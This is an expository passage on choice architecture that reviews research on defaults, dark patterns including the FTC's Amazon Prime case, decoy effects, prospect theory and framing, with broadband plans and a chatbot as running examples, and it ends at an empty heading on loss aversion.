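Enrolment in a workplace pension starts the saving, so the default acts more directly on the outcome. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. White and colleagues give the participation rates as 86% under automatic enrolment and 50% when employees had to sign up. This is stronger evidence than answers about an imaginary move to another state, because the employees had their own money at stake and could leave the plan.

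Madrian and Shea also found that many employees kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default investment fund, a combination few had picked before. A default therefore helps people who would have saved nothing but may hold back people who would have saved more. If 36 more employees in every 100 save 3% of their pay, average saving rises by about 1.1% of pay. The gain is smaller if some others settle for 3% when they would otherwise have chosen 6%.

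Much of the early gain from automatic enrolment also fades. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and colleagues examined nine American retirement plans over a longer period. Employees who are not enrolled automatically often join later, which narrows the gap between them and those who are. Many employees change jobs before they have earned the full right to their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Once Choi and colleagues accounted for these losses, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by about 0.6% of income. Automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate added about 0.3%, partly because many employees opted out of them.

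A pension default has a large effect on participation but a modest one on wealth. A policymaker who wants people to be able to afford retirement needs to know the effect on wealth.

### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets comparing opt-out with opt-in, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, opt-out raised uptake of the preselected option by about 27 percentage points on average.

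That average is the difference between two opposite defaults. The analysis left out comparisons with required choice, so it does not show how many more people would choose Fast if it were preselected than if both boxes were empty. In the 2003 experiment, the two defaults differed by 40 points, but the opt-out group was only 3 points above the neutral group.

Publication bias greatly inflates the average effect for nudges in general, but it is harder to detect in studies of defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues used a method that fills in gaps in the spread of results, and estimated that eight studies with unusually large effects were missing. Including them would raise the average from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that researchers don't bother to report another success for a default. They also warn that a related test can mislead when true effects vary as much as these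 do. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed structure nudges, which include defaults, and found a much lower corrected figure. The two analyses cover different studies and use different corrections, so 0.68 is best treated as an average of the published research and not as a forecast.

The effect of a default would be hard to forecast in any case, because results vary widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, 10 showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative. About 98% of the variation between results could not be attributed to chance. Effects were larger for consumer purchases than elsewhere, and appeared smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold weaker preferences about products, which fits the idea that defaults mostly influence people who are nearly indifferent between the options.

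They also tested the three channels by having two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults were more effective in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, though the result for endowment weakened under a stricter analysis. Scores for effort made no difference, but this is poor evidence that effort is unimportant, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default.

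### When people have time to decide

White and colleagues proposed that defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. In their first experiment, 122 online participants could give a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. Overall, the default made almost no difference, with 50% giving when donation was the default and 48% when it was not. But the default increased giving among people who decided in under 1.6 seconds and reduced it among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

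People who decide quickly may differ in other ways, so later experiments randomly gave participants either 2 seconds to decide or as long as they liked. The table shows the share who donated or, in the second experiment, said they would make an imaginary donation. The last row pools all the team's experiments, including pilots, with 2,359 participants.

| Experiment | 2 seconds: donation default | 2 seconds: no-donation default | Unlimited: donation default | Unlimited: no-donation default |
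|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 73% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| Third | 86% | 32% | 74% | 57% |
| All pooled | 78% | 33% | 61% | 51% |

In the pooled data, the default changed the donation rate by 45 percentage points with a time limit and 10 points without one. A preregistered experiment with a sample meant to represent the American population showed a similar pattern. In that experiment, 66% of participants with unlimited time donated under one default and 64% under the other.

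Part of the effect under the time limit may be mechanical, because anyone who has not clicked after 2 seconds gets the default whether or not it influenced their thinking. In the third experiment, the average decision time under the limit was 2 seconds, which suggests that many people ran out of time. The donation default also had a greater advantage when people did not know about the limit (65 points, compared with 46). White and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the limit guarded against the default, but people who don't expect the page to close are also more likely to run out of time before answering.

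The distinction matters for claims about psychology and for decisions that take longer than 2 seconds, but it hardly matters to an interface designer, since a countdown produces more default choices either way. White and colleagues cite research on parents deciding whether to have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus, in which uptake was 52% when vaccination was the default and 75% when it was not. Yet the default has a powerful effect on pension enrolment even though employees have weeks to think about it, because plenty of time weakens a default only if people use it to decide.

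### Subscriptions and manipulative design

Companies can strengthen a default by making the alternative unpleasant, confusing or slow to reach. Designers call such interfaces dark patterns. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection plan after a survey on privacy. Participants believed that the offer was real and that they would have to pay after a free period.

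The comparison group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw a preselected button to accept, labelled as recommended, next to one marked "other options". People who declined then had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data and give a reason. In this mild version, 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version added pages about identity theft, with a delay before participants could move on, and 41.9% accepted.

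The experiment tested several techniques together, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the preselected button. A second experiment tested several techniques separately and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse were especially effective. The aggressive design made people angry, whereas the mild one provoked little backlash and influenced less educated participants more than educated ones. A company may therefore prefer the mild design, which doubles sales and draws few complaints.

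A subscription adds a second default, because it renews until the customer cancels. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for delivery and video. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their informed consent, for example through checkout pages where the option to buy without joining was hard to find. It also alleged that Amazon knowingly made cancelling difficult. To cancel online, members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem.

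In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law on online subscriptions by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. A few days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The sum consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as enrolling. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the cancellation process was unlawful.

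The inequality above helps explain why a company would add steps to cancellation. Suppose a member values Prime at $10 less than its price for the coming month. The member will cancel if doing so feels like $5 of bother and will put it off if it feels like $15. A member who puts it off every month for a year loses $120 to avoid a single $15 nuisance. The effort of cancelling can deter the member at every renewal, whereas the preselected button needs to work only once.

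### A status quo described by a chatbot

A chatbot can present an option as the status quo without showing a checkbox. Pilli and Nallur tested this with 756 people in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025). Their chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI language model, described one of three imaginary decisions: how to divide a road safety budget, where to invest an inheritance, or which college job to take. It told some participants that one of the two options was already in place, such as the job they currently held, and gave the rest the same choice without a status quo.

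Before the decision, the chatbot led each person through either five easy yes-or-no questions or a harder task with arithmetic and memorising. Pilli and Nallur expected the harder task to make people rely more on the status quo. The table shows how many people chose one of the two options when it was the status quo, and how many chose it when the other option was the status quo.

| Decision and option | Earlier task | Chosen as status quo | Chosen when the other option was | p-value |
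|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: 60% to car safety, 40% to roads | Easy | 39% | 10% | 0.002 |
| | Hard | 54% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Investment: moderate risk | Easy | 76% | 79% | 0.79 |
| | Hard | 85% | 75% | 0.30 |
| Job: prestigious east coast college | Easy | 61% | 51% | 0.37 |
| | Hard | 60% | 48% | 0.26 |

Only the budget decision showed a significant status quo effect at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The effect was significant after both tasks, so it did not depend on mental strain. Most people chose the moderate-risk investment whatever the chatbot presented as the status quo. For the college jobs, Pilli and Nallur suggest that their mostly British participants may not have cared about the difference between American coasts.

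The evidence that harder conversations strengthen the bias is weak. Participants found the hard task much more demanding, as intended, and the estimated bias was slightly larger after it in all three decisions. Pilli and Nallur read this as a consistent trend, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight. The largest change, in the investment decision, was about one standard error, which sampling noise could easily produce with around 40 people per group.

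The experiment shows that a sentence in a conversation can produce a status quo effect in at least one kind of decision. Every participant used the chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether chat is more or less effective than a web page. The choices were imaginary and keeping the status quo took no less effort than changing it, so the experiment provides little evidence about an assistant that renews a real contract unless its user objects.

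## Decoy options

Suppose the broadband provider adds a decoy called Plus, with 250 Mbps for $55. Fast is the target because it is both faster and cheaper than Plus. Basic is the competitor because it is cheaper than Plus but slower.

If adding Plus leads more people to choose Fast, psychologists call this the attraction effect. The provider can then profit from listing Plus even if nobody buys it. Psychologists also call it the asymmetric dominance effect, because Fast dominates Plus but Basic does not. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so a decoy can tie with the target on one attribute, and in experiments it often does.

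### Regularity and independence

Let P(x; S) be the share of people who choose option x from the set S. Regularity says that adding options cannot raise the share of an option that was already there. If every option in set A is also in the larger set B, then

P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B)

If preferences are stable, adding Plus can draw people to Plus but cannot move anyone from Basic to Fast, so Fast's share can only stay the same or fall.

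Independence of irrelevant alternatives is stricter. It says that the ratio between two options' shares stays fixed whatever else is on offer:

P(x; A) / P(y; A) = P(x; B) / P(y; B)

Suppose customers split 50/50 between Fast and Basic, and adding Plus changes the shares to 60% for Fast, 38% for Basic and 2% for Plus. Fast's share has risen, which breaks regularity. The ratio of Fast to Basic has also risen, from 1 to about 1.58, which breaks independence. If Plus had taken its 2% equally from the other two plans, leaving each with 49%, both rules would hold.

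Independence can fail for ordinary reasons. If a second provider offers a plan identical to Fast, the people who want 300 Mbps may divide between the two, so that each fast plan gets 25% and Basic keeps 50%. The ratio of Fast to Basic has then halved, although nobody's preferences have changed. Marketing researchers generalised this into the similarity hypothesis, that a new product takes most of its customers from the products it most resembles. Plus resembles Fast, so under this hypothesis Plus should reduce Fast's share if it has any effect.

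### The 1982 experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found instead that adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 24 comparisons. The 153 business students in the study chose between two or three cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films or television sets, each described by two attributes. A beer, for example, had a price and an average quality rating from a blind taste test. Students picked the decoy itself about 2% of the time.

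The size of the gain depended on the decoy's position. In the beer choice, the target cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. For each of the four kinds of decoy, the table shows a broadband equivalent with Fast as the target and the average gain across all the products.

| How the decoy compares with the target | Beer decoy | Broadband equivalent | Gain for the target |
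|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on the target's weak attribute | $1.80, quality 40 | 300 Mbps, $60 | 13 points |
| Much worse on the target's weak attribute | $1.80, quality 30 | 300 Mbps, $70 | 13 points |
| Worse on both attributes | $2.20, quality 40 | 250 Mbps, $55 | 8 points |
| Worse on the target's strong attribute | $2.20, quality 50 | 250 Mbps, $50 | 4 points (not significant) |

Plus is worse on both attributes. A provider that accepted these averages without question would replace it with a 300 Mbps plan for $60, which is easier to recognise as a bad deal.

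Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 53%, 3 points lower than with the decoys. Huber and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers. If they are right, a decoy should also have little effect on a customer who has already chosen a plan.

### Compromise options and phantoms

A seller can also add an option that some people would reasonably want. A plan with 1,000 Mbps for $90 is faster than Fast, so it is not a decoy in the sense used here. But it makes Fast the middle plan, and options tend to gain share when they move to the middle. Itamar Simonson called this the compromise effect in 1989. Huber and colleagues imagine a shop that cannot sell a $150 camel-hair jacket beside a $100 one until it adds a $250 jacket. The $250 jacket may be the best of the three, so evidence about dominated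 options doesn't automatically apply to it.

A phantom decoy is an attractive option that people can see but not have, such as a 350 Mbps plan for $45 marked "sold out". This plan is faster and cheaper than Fast, though Basic is cheaper still. In the phantom effect, people turn to the available option most like the phantom, which here is Fast. The phantom makes Fast look worse by direct comparison, whereas Plus makes it look better, so the two effects need different explanations.

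### Why an unwanted plan changes the choice

A decoy may work by giving people an easy reason to choose one option. Choosing between Fast and Basic is hard because one is faster and the other cheaper, but choosing between Fast and Plus takes no thought. Someone who wants to justify the purchase, or just to stop deliberating, can settle on Fast because it clearly beats Plus. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the attraction effect also appears in slime moulds, which do not justify their choices. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing the effect in slime moulds, honeybees and hummingbirds.

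A decoy can also change how big a difference seems. With only Basic at $30 and Fast at $50, the $20 gap is the whole price range. Adding Plus at $55 extends the range, so the same gap is 80% of it. If people judge a gap against the range in front of them, Fast will seem less expensive. A more extreme decoy should then help the target more, but in the 1982 study, milder and more extreme decoys helped about equally across the products. They did so even though the range changed considerably. For example, the 20-point quality gap between the two beers was 67% of the range with the milder decoy and 50% with the extreme one.

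Another possibility is that people compare options in pairs, one attribute at a time, and keep a rough count of wins. Without Plus, Fast and Basic have one win each. With Plus added, Fast has three wins, because it beats Basic on speed and Plus on both attributes. Basic has two, because it beats both of the others on price, and Plus has one, because it beats Basic on speed. In some newer models, people also pay more attention to comparisons between similar options, which gives Fast's wins over Plus extra weight. If so, the effect should depend on how easily people can compare the target with the decoy.

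Customers may also learn something from the list, as they may from an anchor. Someone who assumes that every listed plan has buyers could infer from Plus that paying over $50 for broadband is normal.

### The replication dispute of 2014

Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008) made the attraction effect famous with a choice of magazine subscriptions. Students could subscribe to the web edition or pay $125 for both print and web. When Ariely added a print-only subscription, also for $125, the share who chose the combination rose from 32% to 84%.

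In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) could not reproduce this result. When they added the print-only option, the combination's share fell from 26% to 23% among 256 picnickers in Boston, and from 25% to 21% among 2,003 people online. The online result is hard to interpret because 18% of people who saw the print-only option chose it. These people either did not see it as worse or were not reading carefully.

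Frederick and colleagues suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing products entirely in numbers, as nearly all the earlier experiments had done. They ran 19 comparisons with products that people could taste, see in a photograph or recognise by name. The decoys included a mouldy orange, a half-strength Kool-Aid drink and an apartment with a dirty window. None of the comparisons produced a significant attraction effect. On average, the decoy took about 6 points of share and the target lost about 6, so the competitor's share hardly changed. This is roughly what the similarity hypothesis predicts.

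Their most informative experiments kept the options the same and changed only how people saw one attribute. In two, people chose between gambles whose chance of winning appeared either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In a third, they chose between televisions whose picture quality appeared either as a rating or as a sample image.

| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
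|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first set | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second set | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Image | 53% | 35% |

The television experiment had only 240 participants, so Frederick and colleagues repeated it with 4,033 people browsing the web. They again reported an effect for ratings and none for images, but the ratings effect depends on a correction for careless answers. Without it, the target's share went from 29% to 28% when the decoy was added, and 16% chose the decoy. The correction assumes that everyone who chose the decoy was clicking at random, and that equal numbers of random clicks went to each of the other two televisions. That would mean nearly half of the people shown the decoy were clicking at random.

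Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion in the same year. According to Hasan and colleagues, Yang and Lynn found that pictures and verbal descriptions did not produce the decoy effect, for instance when people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite with a lesser-known cola as the decoy.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the attraction effect has boundary conditions. One is that people must be nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor. Someone who dislikes milk will buy orange juice whatever else is on the shelf. The 1982 results suggested that decoys also work less well when people have to check both attributes to see that the target is better than the decoy.

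These conditions explain some of the failures. About 13% of people chose the decoy hotel room and about 13% chose the decoy orange juice, so a fair number did not think the decoys were inferior. The conditions don't explain the gamble results. Almost nobody chose the decoy gamble when it was shown as a wheel, which suggests that people could see it was worse. Preferences between the other two gambles were also closer to even with wheels than with percentages, and this near-indifference should have made a decoy effect more likely with wheels.

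### Pictures that attract and pictures that repel

Later experiments complicated what had seemed to be a dispute about numbers versus pictures. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) distinguish visual quantities, such as size, from visual qualities, such as colour. People can see that one bottle is twice as large as another, but one colour can't be twice another. If a decoy works by making the target's amount look larger, it requires an attribute that varies in amount, such as size.

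In one of their experiments, nearly 1,500 people looked at a photograph of olive oil bottles and chose one to buy. Larger bottles cost more. The decoy was the same size and price as one of the other bottles but contained less oil. A large decoy raised the large bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and a small decoy raised the small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. Both gains are much larger than the average gain in 1982. The effect persisted when the team added price tags, and when they placed the competing bottle between the decoy and the bottle it resembled.

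When the pictures differed in qualities instead, the decoy reduced the target's share. Researchers call this reversal the repulsion effect. A likely cause is that people group the target with the decoy and think less of both. Someone who sees a white shirt beside two blue ones, one of them poorly made, may conclude that the other blue shirt is poorly made too.

The distinction between quantities and qualities accounts for many of the earlier failures to find the effect with flavours, brands and views from a window. It also fits Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021), who found no attraction effect when people chose between films by title. It doesn't account for the wheels, which show a quantity but still produced no effect. Brendl and colleagues themselves regard visual quantities as neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

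When options are shown as quantities, a decoy can even make people less likely to choose the target, which is called repulsion. Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, showed 55 people hundreds of sets of three lotteries. Each lottery had two equally likely prizes, whose sizes were shown by partly filled bars. People had five seconds to choose, while a camera tracked their eyes. Repulsion occurred both when they picked the lottery they preferred and when they judged which bars were fullest. It was weaker the more they compared the same attribute across lotteries instead of taking in each lottery as a whole. This supports the idea that attraction depends on pairwise comparison, but hundreds of quick choices between nearly equal bars are a poor guide to how people choose products such as broadband.

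### A large test in 2025

Hasan and colleagues tested the format of a choice more systematically. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected data, so it would have published a null result too. They asked 2,293 American adults to make 12 choices each between products of the same type (apartments, cars, laptops, walking shoes, highlighters or paper towels). Most saw three options, including a decoy, and the rest saw only two. The attributes appeared as numbers in a table or as bar graphs, in two layouts and six orders, giving 24 combinations for the choices with a decoy.

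The decoy favoured one option for some participants and its rival for others. Hasan and colleagues then calculated the target's share among people who did not choose the decoy:

RST = target choices / (target choices + competitor choices)

The relative choice share of the target (RST) is 0.5 when the decoy has no effect. It was significantly above 0.5 in 23 of the 24 combinations and was often around 0.6. At 0.6, an option would get about 60% of the choices between the target and the competitor when the decoy favoured it, and about 40% when the decoy favoured the other. If the two decoys are equally strong, each moves the split by about 10 points, which is close to the gain in 1982.

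An RST above 0.5 doesn't by itself violate regularity. If adding a decoy changed a 50/50 split between target and competitor to 48% for the target, 32% for the competitor and 20% for the decoy, the RST would be 0.6 even though the target's share had fallen. In earlier experiments of this kind, people chose the decoy about 5–10% of the time. At that rate, an RST of 0.6 means a target share of 54–57%, which is above the original 50% and would still violate regularity on average.

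The effect was weaker with graphs than with tables, and weaker when the competitor was placed between the target and the decoy. It was strongest when people saw the decoy first, then the target, then the competitor. Listing the products in rows rather than columns made no difference. The effect was significant in 20 of the 24 combinations for highlighters and paper towels, which the team had picked because they produced strong effects in earlier research, but in only 11 for apartments, cars and laptops.

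The experiment makes it hard to argue that the attraction effect is an accident of one particular table. It does not refute Frederick and colleagues' main point, because a bar graph of a laptop's rating is still an abstract score, and participants did not handle a laptop, look at an apartment or pay for anything.

### Decoys in real markets

There is much less field evidence. Spektor and colleagues cite Wu and Cosguner (2020), who studied diamond sales at an online retailer, as evidence that the attraction effect also occurs in markets. Diamonds suit this kind of study because shops describe them with standard grades and a price, so one stone often dominates another on those attributes.

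Sales records alone cannot easily isolate the decoy effect, however. A diamond that is better and cheaper than a similar stone is likely to be a bargain compared with many other stones too, and bargains sell quickly whether or not buyers notice the decoy. The analysis has to separate the decoy's effect from that of the good price, which random assignment would do directly. Huber and colleagues suggested in 1982 that a retailer could add decoys to a random sample of its mail-order catalogues and compare the sales. An online shop could run the same test by showing the decoy to a random half of its visitors.

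Until more such tests exist, a decoy is best seen as a technique for specification tables. It should work on people who have no strong preference, see the attributes as numbers or other clear amounts, and can easily tell that the target beats the decoy. It should do little when people know the products well, taste or handle them, or choose by brand. A decoy that is an unpleasant version of the target may drive customers away. Showing attributes as numbers does not guarantee success either. Hasan and colleagues cite Liu and Trueblood (2023), in which people chose between tasks whose length and difficulty were shown as numbers, and the decoy produced weak repulsion.

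### Three plans in a chat

An assistant that recommends broadband will probably list each plan's speed and price as numbers, a few lines apart. This resembles the tables in which decoys have worked most reliably, so adding Plus to the list should make some undecided users more likely to choose Fast. None of these experiments took place in a conversation, so this is an inference. A chat could also weaken the effect, because a user who has just written that they only read email and want to spend under $35 already has a clear preference between Fast and Basic.

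A decoy's effect is harder to predict when a voice assistant presents the plans, because the user hears them one at a time and has to remember them. Evans and colleagues (2021) found that when people saw shapes one after another, in the order target, decoy, competitor, the decoy strongly discouraged them from choosing the target. On a page, a decoy works well in that same order. It is unknown whether people respond to spoken prices as they do to shapes on a screen.

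Large markets contain many bad deals, so an assistant that shows three plans out of fifty can include a real one that makes Fast look better, rather than invent one. Users can protect themselves by asking it to leave out any plan that another plan beats on both speed and price. This would remove Plus but not the 1,000 Mbps plan for $90, which can still make Fast look like a sensible compromise. Letting an agent make the whole decision doesn't guarantee protection either, since decoys can sway language models too.

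## Reference points and the framing of gains and losses

A broadband company lists its Fast plan at $50, beside a crossed-out $80, and its Basic plan at $30. An assistant can describe Fast as "down from $80" or "$20 more than Basic", and both descriptions may be true. The first can make the price seem like a gain and the second like a loss, because each suggests a different reference point. Framing means choosing how to describe an outcome, and it often works by changing the reference point.

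People also bring their own reference points. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, suggest that a person's reference point is usually what they are used to, though social norms, expectations and hopes can also set it. Someone who paid $70 at their last address may see $50 as a saving, whatever the assistant writes.

### Prospect theory's value function

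Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account, first published in 1979, of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. Standard theory assigns utility to the total wealth a person ends up with. Prospect theory assigns value to gains and losses measured from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value v of a change of x dollars as

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or a gain

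v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar matters a little less. A gain of $10 is worth about 7.6, but a gain of $20 is worth only about 14.0. The multiplier 2.25, usually written λ, measures loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which give too much weight to small probabilities, but the weights don't matter when a price is certain.

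The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley, who were paid a flat fee to make choices about gambles on a computer. They would accept an even chance of losing $50 only if they could win about $101, and of losing $100 only if they could win about $202.

Another pair of problems shows more clearly why the reference point matters. The students considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. When the possible loss rose by $30, to $50, the possible win had to rise by $62 to make up for it. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything. Raising the larger prize by only $29 was now enough to make up for a $30 cut in the smaller one. An extra $70 barely changes a person's total wealth, so a theory based on wealth has trouble explaining the difference. Prospect theory explains it by the change in the value function's slope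 at zero.

### What the $50 plan is worth

If the customer compares Fast with the crossed-out $80, the price is a gain of $30:

v(30) = 30^0.88 ≈ +20

If the customer compares it with Basic, the price is a loss of $20:

v(−20) = −2.25 × 20^0.88 ≈ −31

These are units of subjective value, not dollars, and they leave out what the extra speed is worth.

The −31 may be too negative, because people may not feel an ordinary payment as a loss. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that someone buying a car judges the transaction as a whole, rather than treating the cost as a loss and the car as a gift. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler tested something close to this with coffee mugs. People who could choose between a mug and cash valued the mug at about $3.12, while people who could buy it with their own money offered about $2.87. If paying had felt like a loss, the buyers should have offered far less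 than the choosers. Without loss aversion, the $20 difference between the plans would be worth about −14 instead of −31. Loss aversion is more likely to matter when a price is higher than the customer expected.

Thaler separated the value of having a product from the pleasure or annoyance of the deal, which depends on the gap between the price and a reference price. In a 1985 article he asked people to imagine a friend fetching a beer for them to drink on a beach. They would pay a median of $2.65 if it came from a fancy hotel but $1.50 if it came from a run-down grocery. The beer and the beach were the same, but people expected a hotel to charge more.

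People also judge a saving relative to the original price. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. 68% would go when the calculator cost $15, but only 29% when it cost $125. By the same logic, $5 off a $30 broadband plan should attract more interest than $5 off a $200 bundle of broadband, television and phones.

### How a reference point differs from an anchor

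An anchor changes a numerical estimate, whereas a reference point changes how a person values an outcome. A crossed-out $80 beside a $50 price for fast broadband can do both. It works as an anchor if it raises a customer's estimate of the usual price from $50 to $60, and as a reference point if the customer knows the usual price is $50 but still enjoys "saving" $30.

Researchers can separate anchoring from reference-point effects by asking people both to estimate the usual price and to rate the deal. Because of loss aversion, paying $10 more than a reference price should hurt more than paying $10 less pleases, whereas standard accounts of anchoring don't imply that anchors shift estimates more in one direction than the other. The remedies also differ, because market data can correct a bad estimate, but a customer with a perfect estimate may still dislike paying more than last year.

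### Three kinds of framing

Early research on framing gave mixed results. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that researchers had been using one word for risky-choice framing, attribute framing and goal framing, which probably work through different processes.

**Risky-choice framing** changes whether people see a gamble and a sure option as gains or as losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, people imagined an outbreak that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another of 155 read them in terms of deaths.

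| Description | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The programmes have the same consequences in both rows, and the curve of the value function is enough to explain the reversal. With the exponent of 0.88, saving 200 people has a value of about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 93, so the sure option wins. In the version about deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of about −195λ and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −186λ, so the gamble is less bad. λ multiplies both options, so it cannot change which one is better. The disease problem is therefore evidence for diminishing sensitivity but provides almost no evidence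 about loss aversion, although people often cite it for both.

**Attribute framing** means describing one feature of a single thing in positive or negative terms, with no gamble involved. In Levin and Gaeth (1988), *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank when they tasted the beef. A broadband provider might likewise prefer "works 99% of the time" to "fails 1% of the time", though the wording should matter less to a customer who has used the service for a month.

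**Goal framing** means describing either the benefit of doing something or the loss from not doing it. "Choose Fast and your films will load sooner" and "without Fast, your films will load later" recommend the same plan. Because of loss aversion, the loss version should persuade better, but the evidence for this is weak. In 2007, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled 93 studies of messages about preventing disease and found a correlation of only 0.03 between frame and persuasion, in favour of messages about gains. In another experiment, 102 people saw both versions of each kind of frame, a week apart. Risky-choice and attribute frames had reliable effects, but goal frames did not.

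### How well framing effects replicate

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) reported the largest direct test of prospect theory's original evidence in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*. They gave the choices from the 1979 article to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit the time and place. The results replicated for 94% of the items, with somewhat smaller effects, and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts held. Ruggeri and colleagues list six departures from expected utility that these contrasts test, including framing, the appeal of certainty and the overweighting of small probabilities. Loss aversion is not among the six, so the replication does not settle the dispute over it.

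The disease problem has also replicated. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues ran it with more than 6,000 people in the Many Labs project and found an effect size d of about 0.6, roughly half the original. Framing has a similar-sized effect on moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and reported an average d of 0.50 when different people saw different frames. Correcting for publication bias lowered this average.

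A harder problem is that the two versions of the disease problem differ in which outcomes they mention. The gamble mentions both a good and a bad outcome in each version, but the sure option mentions only a good one in the version about lives saved and only a bad one in the version about deaths. A person who simply avoids the gloomier description would therefore choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second, so a value function isn't needed to explain the reversal. "200 people will be saved" can also mean "at least 200", which would make the sure option better than one that saves exactly 200.

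In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 combinations of option descriptions, some matched and some mismatched. How positive or negative the descriptions sounded explained much of what people chose, which prospect theory does not predict, but a considerable framing effect remained in the balanced design. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the test with 1,697 people, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions of every option, and replicated the effects. The paper warns that the direction and size of the effect still depend on how fully the options are described. The effect measured with one wording of the disease problem therefore poorly predicts the effect with another.

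### Does a frame carry information?

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie object to treating framing effects as errors. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they point out that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers do not choose their words at random. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before and "half full" if it was empty before, so a listener who infers the glass's history from the wording is reasoning well. By the same argument, a butcher who mentions how lean the beef is may be hinting that it is leaner than most.

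In their wide review, *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly regard framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. If they are right, two wordings may not present the same options, and the invariance requirement of standard theory does not strictly apply.

The argument explains attribute framing well, but listeners can still make mistakes. If a seller always picks the flattering description, that choice reveals nothing about the beef, so a customer who takes "75% lean" as a sincere hint gives the words too much weight. The inference is reasonable in ordinary conversation but fails when the speaker has something to sell. Writing down both descriptions before deciding removes whatever part of the effect comes from attention alone.

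Query theory explains framing effects through attention and memory. It proposes that people ask themselves questions one at a time, and that the answers to early questions make answers to later ones harder to recall. Someone offered a discounted plan may first think of reasons to accept and then struggle to recall reasons to refuse. *A meta analysis of query theory* (2025) combines 27 papers and finds that frames change the order of people's thoughts (d = 0.34), and that the order and content of those thoughts explain part of the effect on choice. Changing the order cut the frame's effect from d = 0.92 to 0.39, which suggests that listing the case for the less prominent option first is an easy precaution.

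### The dispute over loss aversion

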